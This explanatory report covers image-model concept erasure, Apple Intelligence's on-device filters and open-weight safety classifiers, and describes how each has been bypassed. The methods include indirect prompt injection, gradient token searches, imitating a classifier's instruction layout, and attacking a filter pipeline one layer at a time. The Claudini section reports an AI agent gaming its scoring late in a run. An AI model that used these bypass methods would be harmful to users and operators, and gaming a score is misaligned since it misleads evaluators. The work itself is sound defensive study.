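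Developers can remove unwanted images before training, as some developers of language models do with dangerous texts. Rando and colleagues thought this would probably prevent more misuse than any output filter. Stability AI tried it with Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was expensive to train, taking 150,000 GPU hours. Gandikota and colleagues compared that model with version 1.4 on 4,703 prompts from a benchmark for inappropriate images. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 of the older model's images and 417 of the newer one's, a reduction of nearly half.

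Some users were angry that the new model could no longer draw what they wanted. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*, Stability AI's head, Emad Mostaque, replied that users could train such content back in. He added that no critic had explained why anyone should publish a model trained on both explicit pictures and pictures of children. That is a good argument for filtering the training data, since a model can combine things it has learned separately. But because users can train the content back in, filtering does little to stop a determined user, who now has to collect pictures and fine-tune the model instead of skipping a module.

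Gandikota and colleagues wanted a cheaper method that would work on a finished model. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step. At every step it predicts the noise twice, once with the written request and once without, and the difference between the predictions indicates how the request should change the picture. Normally the program exaggerates this difference. To erase a concept, the researchers fine-tuned the model to reverse it. The new target is

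ε₀ − η(ε_c − ε₀),

where ε₀ is the original model's prediction without the concept, ε_c is its prediction with the concept, and η sets the strength of the erasure. If ε₀ is 5 and ε_c is 7 at some point in the picture, then with η = 1 the target is 3, as far below 5 as the concept had pushed it above. The method takes 1,000 training steps and needs no new pictures, because the original model supplies the targets.

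Which weights to change depends on what is being removed. Some weights connect the picture to the words of the request, and changing only those suits an artist's style, which users ask for by name. Nudity can appear even when the request doesn't mention it, so the researchers changed the other weights to remove it. They concluded that the method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", but later work has superseded that claim.

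### Whether erased concepts return

*Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) reports that when the erasure of a concept depended on particular wording, users can sometimes bring the concept back with differently worded requests that have related meanings. The paper's newer erasure method adds reference pictures to cover more of the concept.

Fine-tuning can also undo erasure by accident. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, erased guns from Stable Diffusion by several methods and then fine-tuned each model on four pictures of a dog, as a pet owner might. With Gandikota and colleagues' method, guns came back in 2% of tests before this fine-tuning and 24% after it. Two other common ways of fine-tuning raised the rate to 6% and 10%. The success rate of one technique for finding requests that defeat the erasure rose from 20% to 51% after fine-tuning on the dog pictures, while that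 of another fell from 47% to 24%.

Li and colleagues trace the problem to attention heads, small units in the network that combine information from different places. Some heads barely change during ordinary fine-tuning, and fine-tuning after an erasure tends to bring them back towards their original behavior. They therefore froze the 30 most stable heads and made the erasure in the remaining weights. After fine-tuning on the dog pictures, guns returned in 6% of tests, compared with 34% when they froze no heads.

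Their own comparison leaves some doubt about this explanation. Freezing 30 random heads, or the 30 least stable ones, held the figure to 4%. Freezing the stable heads worked better only against requests designed to defeat the erasure, and much of that advantage existed before any fine-tuning. Freezing part of the network clearly helped, but there is weaker evidence that it has to be the stable heads.

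That experiment did not test whether someone could deliberately restore the erased guns. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method and others that edit the weights cannot guarantee that a concept stays erased if a user trains the model on pictures of it. If the original model is public, as Stable Diffusion is, a user can download that instead.

### The hidden list again

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, subtracted the original model's weights from the edited ones to identify which concepts the developer had chosen to erase. This worked even though a model with concepts erased comes with no list of vectors to decode.

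Suppose the network receives "gun" as (1, 0) and "church" as (0, 1), and the erasure changes one row of weights from (2, 5) to (−1, 5). The difference is (−3, 0). Multiplying it by the vector for "gun" gives −3, and multiplying it by the vector for "church" gives 0, so the edit concerned guns. Real word vectors overlap much more, so Deng and colleagues first reduce the influence of the directions that most words share. They then pick the word that explains most of the change, then the word that explains most of what remains, and so on. They stop where confidence drops sharply.

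They tested this on three image generators and more than a dozen erasure methods, with up to 20 everyday objects erased at once. In every setting, they recovered the exact list of erased objects for at least 94% of the models, and it took seconds. The obvious alternative, generating pictures with both models and comparing them, is far slower. It also found only 16% of the objects when five had been erased by Gandikota and colleagues' method, even though the researchers had specified how many to look for.

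The leak matters most when the list is sensitive. A developer that erases certain real people to protect their privacy also reveals whom it chose to protect. But the attack works by subtracting the original weights, so it fails if the developer erases the concepts before publishing any version. It also needs a vocabulary that includes the erased concepts.

### What newer image models include

Developers now combine these methods. Stability AI's transparency report describes further fine-tuning to remove harmful concepts that testers find before release. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev*, which describes a 32-billion-parameter model, lists training data filtered for pornography and known child abuse images, fine-tuning that suppresses certain concepts, and bundled filters for requests and pictures. The licence requires users to run filters or review pictures by hand, and the company may contact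 known operators at random to check. An anonymous user can ignore these requirements as easily as in 2022, but an identifiable business has a reason to comply.

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B* states that filters or manual review are compulsory for the versions with 9 billion parameters. The company only encourages filters for the 4-billion versions, which have a more permissive licence, so those versions depend more on the safeguards in their weights.

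Black Forest Labs hired the testing firm Cinder to test its models. Cinder's testers tried about 3,800 requests for sexual images of children or of real people without their consent, and human reviewers judged the results. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports that the extra fine-tuning removed between 77% and 98% of the vulnerabilities in earlier versions, and that the FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many as other popular open-weight models, with the small FLUX.2 models doing best. The results are encouraging for people who use the models unmodified, but the company paid for the test and published only relative figures for the comparison with competitors.

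The test did not measure whether the safeguards survive fine-tuning. Black Forest Labs expects that undoing them will take more skill, data and computing power than with other models, which is plausible but still a forecast. Fine-tuning also keeps getting cheaper. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), released in October, includes a version built for fine-tuning, and a compressed build can generate pictures on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory.

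Cinder's later tests suggested that ordinary moderation by a FLUX.2 model's operator could catch nearly everything that still gets through. Many operators do not seem to moderate that well. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the campaign group AI Forensics tested the nine most-used image-editing tools on Hugging Face, and seven produced a fake nude in response to a basic request. Those tools run on a website, so visitors cannot remove a filter the operator has installed. France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator and the police service for illegal online content.

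## The on-device filters of Apple Intelligence

Anyone who runs an open-weight image generator can leave out its filter. Apple tried to prevent this for the language model on its phones and computers by letting apps reach the model only through the operating system. The model is part of Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that Apple announced in June 2024. The company's technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), puts its size at about 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. Other companies' apps have been able to use the model since 2025.

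### One route to the model

An app that needs a summary of a web page sends the page and an instruction to the operating system, which runs the model and returns the answer. Apple has published few details of the steps in between, but the security organisation RSAC worked out a likely design from the outside. According to RSAC's *Rotten Apples*, a filter first checks everything the app has sent. If it detects unsafe content, the request fails and the model never runs. Otherwise the model writes an answer, which another filter checks before the app receives it. Both checks happen inside the same call to the operating system, so the app cannot get an unchecked answer. As far as RSAC could tell, users and apps also have no direct access to the model's weights.

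Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for app developers, confirms that filters cover both input and output. The output filter is supposed to stop harmful text even if a prompt gets past the input filter. Apple has also trained the model to be cautious, so a harmful answer has to get through three layers. The talk compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where something falls through only if the holes line up.

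The filters also block harmless requests. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer asks developers to send in prompts that the filters block by mistake. The engineer adds that developers may turn the filters off in some cases, although the model may still refuse to answer. Only the app's developer can make this choice, not the phone's owner or an outside attacker.

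In June 2026 Apple announced a larger system, with a new 3-billion-parameter model, a 20-billion-parameter one for its most capable devices, and separate filter models for different languages. Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering, so Julien Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, used only the Mac's own monitoring tools to observe the larger model as it ran. A separate process held two safety models of 300 million parameters each, one of them for images, which together took up about a third of the memory the whole system was using. The system log also named a list of forbidden output tokens, the pieces of words from which a language model builds its text. Simon inferred the safety models' functions from their names, so this description is tentative.

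### What outsiders could read

In the summer of 2024, Apple released test versions of its operating systems with some of the new features. The Verge reported that August that a user of the Mac version had found files containing the plain-English instructions Apple placed before a user's request. One instruction was not to hallucinate, which means making things up, and another was to avoid negative themes.

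Part of the image safeguard was also a written instruction to a model. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) thought the instructions looked easy to subvert, especially the one for images. A model that judges content by following a written instruction might also follow a competing instruction hidden in that content. The Decoder reported that a developer named Zhou soon made the test version abandon its assigned task and answer something else, but it credited Apple with making this harder than in many chatbots. The readable files helped Zhou by showing how Apple arranged its own instructions around the user's text.

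In mid-2025, someone published decrypted copies of the rule files that Apple's filters use. Encryption had kept casual readers out, but a device has to decrypt the rules to apply them, so a determined owner can find them. On the forum Hacker News, a reader called trebligdivad was amused to find many rules for avoiding the subject of death next to rules for capitalising Apple's brand names correctly. Another reader described the list as mostly racial terms, politics, politicians and words such as "immigrant". The rules therefore served both to prevent abuse and to protect Apple's image.

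Such a list is much easier to exploit than a classifier's weights, because an attacker needs only a word with the right meaning that isn't on it. One reader noticed that the rules didn't seem to include "unalive", a common online substitute for words about suicide and killing. Adding that word is easy, but people will invent another. A classifier that responds to meaning may still catch the new word, so a gap in the list does not prove that the whole system would let the text through.

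Readers of the files also learned about word lists that Apple's customers had no other way to check. A person whose phone won't summarise a news article about immigration can now suspect a word list, where before they might have blamed the model or the article. Rando and colleagues wanted the same benefit from open documentation of the Stable Diffusion filter.

Apple leaves many of its smaller models less protected than those rule files. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,137 model files collected from Apple devices and system software, and 368 of them contained weights that anyone with the file could read. These models do jobs such as sorting text messages and predicting battery use. One of the text-message models labelled all 20 test messages correctly, but alterations to the text that didn't require reading the weights changed its label on 13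 of them. The iPhone, the iPad and the researchers' test device had identical copies of this model, and the same alterations produced identical results on all three. An attacker who practises on one Apple device can therefore expect the same results on another that has the same file.

The test used only twenty messages, and sorting advertisements from receipts is a different task from blocking harmful text. The study is more informative about how well these devices keep their models locked. Apple keeps system files on a sealed part of the disk, and the device checks the seal when it starts. Agyemang and colleagues bypassed these restrictions on a virtual iPhone and changed 16 bytes in a model that helps decide which suggestions to show. The model then gave a different answer for seven of eight test inputs, and the researchers saw no further check on its weights while it was running. Restarting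 the device restored the original model. The seal therefore stops an app or a remote attacker from editing a model, but not someone who has taken control of how the device starts.

### An instruction hidden in a web page

RSAC's test assumed a remote attacker with no physical access to the phone. For example, an app might use Apple's model to summarise web pages or emails, and the attacker might plant an instruction in a page that the app will read. The model receives the page's text together with the app's task, and it may follow the planted instruction instead of treating it as text to summarise. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

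The planted text had to get past both filters and make the model obey. RSAC combined a known text-display trick with an instruction that a computer search had tuned so that models would follow it. For each test, the researchers randomly picked an ordinary task, such as changing a text to American spelling, and an offensive or harmful sentence for the model to produce. They surrounded the attack with a paragraph from Wikipedia, because a real attacker often controls only part of a page. Of 100 such prompts, 76 got past the model's own guardrails and both filters.

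With a sample of 100, the 76% success rate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. The researchers also wrote the harmful sentences themselves, so the rate could differ for an attacker with other aims. Even the low end of that range is a serious failure for three layers of defence. If the layers failed independently and each missed the same share of attacks, each would have to miss about 91% to let 76% through, because 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 is about 0.75. More likely, the layers shared a weakness that the same input exposed.

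RSAC did not need to read the filters to bypass them. 9to5Mac's *Researchers detail how a prompt injection attack bypassed Apple Intelligence protections* reports that the researchers succeeded without being certain how the filtering worked. According to AppleInsider, an attacker needed only to send text through the normal interface, with no access to the weights. The test is therefore poor evidence that publishing the rule files made Apple's users less safe. It is better evidence that putting a filter on a device helps attackers even if its contents stay secret, because anyone who buys the device can try one input after another without Apple seeing.

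The harm the attack could have done is harder to estimate. The test measured whether the model produced a chosen sentence, which in one example only swore at the user. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* warns that an attacker might also have manipulated health records or family videos in apps that used the model. The researchers did not test this, and they accept that the damage would depend on what data and functions each developer had opened to the model. If an app only displays a summary, an attacker could use it to deceive the reader. If the model can also send messages or change records, a planted instruction may trigger those actions even if the reader is not deceived.

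RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and 1 million people were already using vulnerable apps. It counted App Store reviews of apps that Apple had showcased and assumed that 0.5% to 5% of customers write one, so 5,000 reviews could mean anywhere from 100,000 to 1 million customers. The researchers then estimated how many of the downloads were recent enough to include the model. The resulting range is a rough guess. RSAC saw no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside its own tests.

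### Five months to a repair

RSAC told Apple about the attack on 15 October 2025. Apple shipped protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4 on 24 March 2026, and RSAC published its findings in April. Petros Efstathopoulos, RSAC's head of research, told The Register (2026) that the update prevents the attack his team had developed, but called prompt injection in general "a cat and mouse problem". Apple did not answer The Register's questions. RSAC gives no success rate for the updated systems, so it is unclear how well they resist variations on the attack.

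Still, Apple could repair a filter on devices it had already sold, which Stability AI could not do for people who had downloaded Stable Diffusion. Apple can update the rule files too. Someone who studied the copies published in 2025 knows what the filter blocked then, but Apple can add words, retrain a classifier or put another check behind it. Each change makes a published or extracted copy less useful to attackers, who have to test the filter again.

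Apple has not explained why it took as long as five months to fix a known vulnerability. It may have needed the time to find a fix that didn't block too many harmless requests, since developers were already complaining that the filters blocked them. The devices' design does not seem to require such a wait. Agyemang and colleagues found that some of Apple's models change only with the operating system, while others arrive as separate downloads. Simon observes that the safety models in macOS 27 run apart from the main model, so Apple could update them separately. Apple nevertheless released the fix for RSAC's attack in a full system update.

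Until Apple's update arrived, owners could do little except avoid apps that combined Apple's model with sensitive data. Owners who have not installed it are now worse off than before, because RSAC's description of the attack is public. An attacker can also compare a device running the old version with an updated one to learn what Apple changed. This could reveal other weaknesses in the old filter, which still runs on every phone that hasn't been updated.

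Most owners have a good reason to update, however, because they are the victims of this attack and want the filter to work. Zingg and colleagues' objection that wrongdoers won't install a patch does not apply here, since the attack targets someone else's phone. Some owners may want forbidden text from the model themselves, but they have little reason to bypass Apple's filters to get it. Apple advises against relying on this small model for facts or code, and larger open-weight models are free to download and can be run without any filter.

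## gpt-oss-safeguard and other open-weight safety classifiers

Several companies publish safety classifiers that anyone can download, whereas Apple hides its filters inside the operating system. People who run a chatbot, a forum or an app can use these classifiers to check what users write and what a model answers. An attacker who uses such a service can study a downloaded copy of its classifier but cannot switch off the one on the server.

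### From fixed categories to written policies

Meta pioneered this kind of classifier in *Llama Guard* (2023) by fine-tuning a language model with 7 billion parameters to label conversations. According to *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks through Chain of Thought* (2024), the model sorts harmful content into six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. An operator could describe other categories in the prompt, but the model had learned what counts as harmful from examples labeled with Meta's categories.

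Traditional classifiers are not given the policy behind their labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) cites the classifiers in the company's Moderation API, a service for developers, as an example. People label thousands of examples according to the policy, and the classifier learns to recognize what the unsafe ones have in common. If the policy changes, people have to relabel examples and retrain the model.

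OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard on 29 October 2025 in two sizes, 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The model takes a policy that the operator wrote and the content to judge. It writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, then gives a verdict. OpenAI had developed the method for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

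Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are closer to Llama Guard. Their developers fine-tuned general language models with 0.6 billion parameters or more. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which an operator can treat as either safe or unsafe. Mistral's Shieldstral, released in August 2026, has 3 billion parameters. Like gpt-oss-safeguard, it takes the operator's policy as input, but the policy is written as a yes-or-no question, and the model outputs a single score instead of a chain of reasoning.

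### One post under an invented policy

Suppose a gardening forum's rules forbid members to sell goods or post home addresses. A member writes that she has six spare tomato seedlings, free to anyone who can collect them on Saturday.

With its standard categories, Llama Guard would label the post safe because none of them fits. It would probably also label the post safe if she asked £2 for each seedling, which breaks the forum's rules but isn't one of Meta's six harms.

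gpt-oss-safeguard receives the forum's rules together with the post. It might reason that the post offers goods, so the first rule could apply, but that the seedlings are free, so this isn't a sale. The post names a day but no address, so the second rule doesn't apply either, and the verdict is that the post may stay. With a price of £2, the same steps lead to a violation. If the forum later decides to allow sales, the operator only has to edit a sentence. A moderator can also read the reasoning to see where a wrong verdict came from, although OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that aren't in the policy.

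For Shieldstral, the operator turns the first rule into a question, such as "Does this post offer goods for sale?" The model computes one number for the answer "yes" and another for "no". Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, give the formula that turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

score = e^(yes) / (e^(yes) + e^(no)).

If the numbers for the post about free seedlings are 1 for "yes" and 4 for "no", the score is 2.7/(2.7 + 54.6), or about 0.05. That is well below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the post passes. Checking the rule about addresses takes a second question and a second run.

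A model's answer doesn't automatically depend on such a question. Calvi and colleagues therefore trained Shieldstral on pairs in which the text stays the same and the question changes. A text that violates one category appears once with a question about that category, where the right answer is "yes", and once with a question about a similar category, where it is "no". They measured the effect with the F1 score, which combines the share of violations that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On policies absent from its training data, the model scored 61.1% after training on public data alone and 84.4% after they added pairs written by a language model.

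A classifier that follows the operator's policy also inherits the policy's gaps. The gardening forum has no rule against threats, so the classifier might allow one. *SingGuard* (2026) describes another classifier of this type and acknowledges that the classifier may label a risk safe if the policy doesn't cover it. An attacker who finds such a gap can exploit it without access to the weights.

### Who uses them, and why companies publish them

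Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, counted Hugging Face downloads of open-weight safety classifiers up to February 2025. Meta's Llama Guard series accounted for 87% of them, and Llama Guard 3 8B alone was downloaded more than a million times. Bassani and Sanchez infer that several generative AI services rely on Llama Guard 3 8B, though a download doesn't show that anyone used the model.

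The chat service Discord and two smaller companies, SafetyKit and Tomoro, tested gpt-oss-safeguard before its release. OpenAI uses its own reasoning model, Safety Reasoner, on the output of its image and video generators, among other things. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of all computing power, so OpenAI often runs small, fast classifiers first and applies the reasoning model only to what they pick out. Shieldstral is meant for operators with less money. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) states that it runs on one graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, and Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* states that operators have to host it themselves. The model's description on Hugging Face, *Shieldstral 1.0*, also recommends it for small devices, where the person holding the device might be the attacker.

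OpenAI prepared the release with ROOST, an organisation that promotes open-source safety tools. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* argues that moderation affects millions of people who cannot see how it works, and that organisations should be able to apply their own rules instead of adopting OpenAI's. It also praises the model as a shared resource that nobody can withdraw. A small forum can therefore count on the classifier remaining available, though old copies will keep any flaws they have.

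OpenAI did not release its best classifier, Safety Reasoner. In an internal test, Safety Reasoner scored 52.2% and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard scored 43.6%. The test counted an answer as correct only if it was right under several policies at once. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can beat gpt-oss-safeguard at a particular task. Calvi and colleagues found that Shieldstral and the same gpt-oss-safeguard model both had an average F1 of 84.9% on public text benchmarks.

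### Attacks without the weights

Public benchmarks can overstate a classifier's accuracy. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten open-weight classifiers, not including gpt-oss-safeguard, on 1,445 prompts, 935 of them harmful. Young did not use the classifiers' weights to construct attacks. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard was the most accurate, classifying 85.3% of the prompts correctly. Its accuracy was 91.0% on prompts from public collections but only 33.8% on the 145 that Young wrote for the test.

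| Classifier | Harmless prompts allowed | Harmful prompts blocked | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.2% | 82.0% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 88.0% | 77.1% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.1% | 57.6% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 95.9% | 32.2% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 97.3% | 21.8% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

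The last two columns are not directly comparable. More than a third of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were. A classifier that lets nearly everything through therefore scores lower on the new prompts even if it is no worse at recognising harm. This explains the apparent drop for Llama Guard 3 8B, which caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both groups. It doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's drop, because Young's figures imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only about a third of the harmful new ones.

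Young suspects that some developers trained their classifiers on the public prompts but cannot prove it. The new prompts may instead be harder, since many present a harmful request as business or research. Some are also questions an honest person could reasonably ask, such as which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access or information). A classifier that allows this question hasn't clearly made a mistake, so the 33.8% figure probably overstates the problem somewhat.

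Two classifiers sometimes answered a harmful request instead of labelling it. NVIDIA's Nemotron did so in 13.6% of its responses and one version of Granite Guardian in 11.1%. According to Young, this probably happened because the developers started from models trained to chat, and fine-tuning did not fully replace that behavior. An operator can prevent most of the harm by never showing the classifier's output to users.

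Even spelling mistakes can get unsafe prompts past a classifier. Bassani and Sanchez put one typing error into each keyword of 100 very unsafe prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B missed one of the original prompts, but 20 when the researchers used the most effective kind of error for each prompt.

### Attacks with the weights

An attacker who has the weights can use them to search for text that, when added to an unchanged harmful request, makes a "safe" verdict more probable. A classifier of this kind is a language model, so it assigns a probability to every possible next token before it writes a verdict. The gradient gives an estimate of which replacements in the added text would raise the probability of "safe". A program tries the most promising replacements, keeps the best and repeats. The resulting text often looks like gibberish to a person.

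Bassani and Sanchez ran a search like this against 15 models, 13 of them built as safety classifiers. One added token was enough to get an unsafe prompt past them 44.5% of the time on average. With four tokens, the search succeeded on at least 81% of the prompts for every model.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares attacks with and without gradients on a single open-weight classifier. A search through a fixed collection of ready-made framings, guided by the classifier's scores, changed 1 of 15 verdicts. A gradient attack with a small computing budget changed 21 of 30. Access to the weights may not account for the whole difference, because the samples are small and the gradient attack could write any text, while the search was limited to its collection. But testing only with the framings would have made this classifier seem quite robust.

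OpenAI's technical report covers such attacks only briefly. OpenAI considers resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, less important for gpt-oss-safeguard than for a chatbot because it recommends the model for internal use only. This reasoning is only partly convincing, since a classifier used inside a company still processes text written by outsiders. OpenAI did test whether a user's message could make the model write a forbidden phrase. The 20-billion-parameter version scored 51.2%, compared with 63.9% for the general model it was made from (higher is better). OpenAI did not know why the classifier did worse.

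*Claudini* (2026) tested the 20-billion-parameter version against a stronger attacker. The researchers wanted to know whether AI agents could improve the search algorithms, so they gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, 33 published algorithms, the results of each and a program that scored new ones. The agent wrote a variant, ran it and studied the result for 100 rounds, practising on the same harmful request each time.

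The researchers then tried the algorithms on 40 other requests, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. With the best published algorithm, the classifier wrongly passed 19 of them (47.5%). With algorithms from two independent runs of the agent, it wrongly passed 30 (75%) and 32 (80%). With only 40 requests, the 80% figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Each attack could use up to 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. That would take about 17 minutes on a graphics card that sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the cost of computing would not stop many attackers.

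The published algorithms fitted the practice request more closely than the agent's did, but their success carried over less well to other requests. The agent mostly combined parts of existing algorithms and adjusted their settings, without any fundamentally new idea. Late in one run it began to game the scoring, for example by searching for lucky random starting points, which improved its result on the practice request but not on the others.

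The test covered one model of 20 billion parameters, and the researchers attacked the classifier alone. A real attacker also needs the chatbot behind it to answer a request that has strange text attached, and the chatbot may refuse. The operator's policy may also differ from the one the attacker practised with. *Claudini* describes the potential for serious misuse as limited, partly because its algorithms need access to gradients. That requirement is less reassuring for gpt-oss-safeguard than for a hosted model, since anyone can download the weights and compute the gradients. The attacks worked despite the model's ability to reason about a policy.

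### Training classifiers on attacks

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer creates attacks on the classifier, labels them correctly and trains the classifier on them. IBM trained Granite Guardian this way, on data that included texts from the same kind of gradient search that Bassani and Sanchez used. They ran their search against the trained weights, so their attack could adapt to the defence. A single token got past the four versions they tested between 8% and 41% of the time, which is better than average. Four tokens got past them at least 93% of the time.

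Granite Guardian had also learned to treat disguise as a sign of harm. It flagged at most 3 of 100 harmless prompts in plain spelling, and at least 92 after Bassani and Sanchez replaced some letters with similar-looking symbols. Few people write to a chatbot like that, but the result casts doubt on Granite Guardian's good scores against disguised harmful prompts, since it would have flagged many of them regardless of their content.

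*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) addresses a narrower weakness, in which text that imitates the layout of a classifier's instructions can lead it to judge a harmless passage instead of the harmful request. Kanwat trained Shieldstral to give any text at least the score of its most harmful part. If the original classifier gives the request 0.99, the harmless passage 0.01 and the two together 0.02, the training target for the combination is 0.99. On variants of the attack not included in training, the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 0.8% in one training run and 1.6% in another. Accuracy on ordinary text hardly changed.

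Kanwat then tested attackers who had the trained weights and knew the recipe. A search guided by the classifier's scores succeeded on 47 of 50 requests, compared with all 50 before the training, and a gradient attack succeeded on all 20 requests it was tried on. On 26 of the 47, adding ordinary harmless text was enough, without imitating the instructions. The training had blocked the known attack but left a broader weakness. A version that also marked the boundaries of the user's text with special tokens did better, though it still failed on 34 of 50 requests, and Kanwat did not run the gradient attack on it.

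The same training worked on a small version of Llama Guard 3, where the attack's success rate fell from 82.0% to 2.5%. But the classifier also flagged 22.5% of harmless texts that contained a similar imitation, up from 2.4%. Kanwat doesn't know why this side effect was so much worse than for Shieldstral.

Gamma-Guard leaves the original weights alone and adds small layers between them. A language model begins by turning each token into a list of numbers, x. One of the new layers computes a correction, Δ(x), and the model continues with

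x + γΔ(x).

The number γ starts near zero, so at first the classifier behaves almost as before. Training then adjusts γ and the correction to cancel some of the disturbance an attack causes. Other added layers help the model focus on the important words. *Gamma-Guard* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) needed only 300 ordinary and 300 attacked examples for this training. The additions make the model less than 0.1% larger and about 2% slower.

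Lv and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 8B with 12 kinds of attack on three sets of prompts. Its average accuracy under attack rose from 3% to 94% on the first set, from 2% to 92% on the second and from 22% to 87% on the third. Accuracy on unaltered prompts fell by 8 percentage points, which is a lot for an operator whose users are mostly harmless. The gains may be smaller on other prompts and types of attack, because the training examples came from the same three sets and included the same broad types of attack. They describe no attack designed against the added layers. If a developer published these layers with the classifier, an attacker could compute gradients through them as easily as through the rest, and Kanwat's experience suggests this could undo much of the improvement.

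*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) develops an automated attacker alongside a classifier based on Qwen3Guard. The attacker collects ways of disguising a request, combines them and learns from its failures. The classifier trains on the results, and the attacker then targets the new version. DARWIN also disguises harmless prompts in the same ways, so that the classifier cannot rely on the disguise the way Granite Guardian did. The classifier caught an average of 95.0% of the harmful prompts across nine benchmarks and let almost all ordinary harmless ones through.

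This attacker adapts to the defence but works without the weights. The same is true of the attacker in *SelfGrader* (2026), a paper on another jailbreak detector, which reports that a random search against the detector barely strengthened an existing attack. Neither result shows how well the classifier would resist an attack that uses gradients. The classifier in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* resisted one gradient-free search but failed on 70% of the requests in the gradient attack.

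*Claudini* proposes that developers use agents like its own to attack every new defence, and that nobody should believe a claim of robustness that hasn't survived this. Such testing doesn't fix a defence by itself, and *Claudini* does not report any attempt to retrain gpt-oss-safeguard on the attacks. But the testing gives a more realistic estimate of how often an attacker could succeed. A developer who had used only the best published algorithm would have put the success rate at 47.5%, when 80% was possible. The agents' algorithms also succeeded in all 50 test cases against a 70-billion-parameter language model that had been adversarially trained to resist planted instructions, compared with 82% for the best older algorithm after tuning.

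An attacker can return to the same weights a year later with better agents than were available for testing before release. Operators can respond by continuing to train their own copy. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a classifier in commercial use whose owners fine-tune a 1.7-billion-parameter model in rounds as new attacks appear. After each round, they test it on six public benchmarks to see whether learning the new attacks has made it worse at ordinary moderation.

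## Published filters in front of a hosted model

If an operator keeps retraining a published classifier, the filter in use will differ somewhat from the one an attacker can download. The attacker can still test attacks on the public version, so the service's safety depends largely on how many of those attacks also get past the retrained filter.

Services also tend to use several checks, typically an input filter for requests, a main model trained to refuse, and an output filter for answers. An attack has to get past all three, not just a single classifier like the one in *Claudini*.

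### Attacking one layer at a time

FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, built and attacked such a pipeline with the UK AI Security Institute. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) placed filters before and after Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They tried several published safety classifiers as filters, including ShieldGemma and Llama Guard. The best filter was Gemma 2, a general-purpose Google model with 9 billion parameters, which they gave only written instructions and a few examples. It did better than ShieldGemma, a fine-tuned version of the same model.

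The main test used ClearHarm, a set of requests that are unambiguously harmful. An attack counted as successful only if the answer received the highest harmfulness rating. Three earlier attacks had a 0% success rate against the pipeline with Gemma 2 filters, but none of them was designed for use against a pipeline. One rephrases a request persuasively, another disguises it, and the third alters it at random.

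STACK attacks the layers in turn. It searches for text that makes a harmful request look harmless to the input filter, and for other text that makes the answer look harmless to the output filter. It uses an older rephrasing method to get the model to answer. The combination succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm requests, with up to 40 rephrasings of each.

The attacker in this test could not read the filters' weights or scores, but could tell which layer had blocked an attempt. This helps a great deal because the attacker can work on one layer at a time. Similarly, a lock with three ten-digit dials can take 1,000 tries to open, but at most 30 if each dial clicks at the right digit. Even with this help, the search took 507 hours of computing on an H100, a high-end graphics processor. Against a real service, the search for a way past the input filter alone would have required more than 300,000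 trial requests, which an operator would almost certainly notice.

McKenzie and colleagues then prepared the attack on their own stand-in pipeline and transferred it to the target. This version succeeded on 33% of the requests and took only 15 hours of computing. The real service would have received just the 40 rephrasings of each harmful request. The attacker had no copy of the target's filter, and the stand-in's filters used a different language model with much simpler instructions. An operator who uses a published filter unchanged gives attackers a much better stand-in, so the success rate might be higher.

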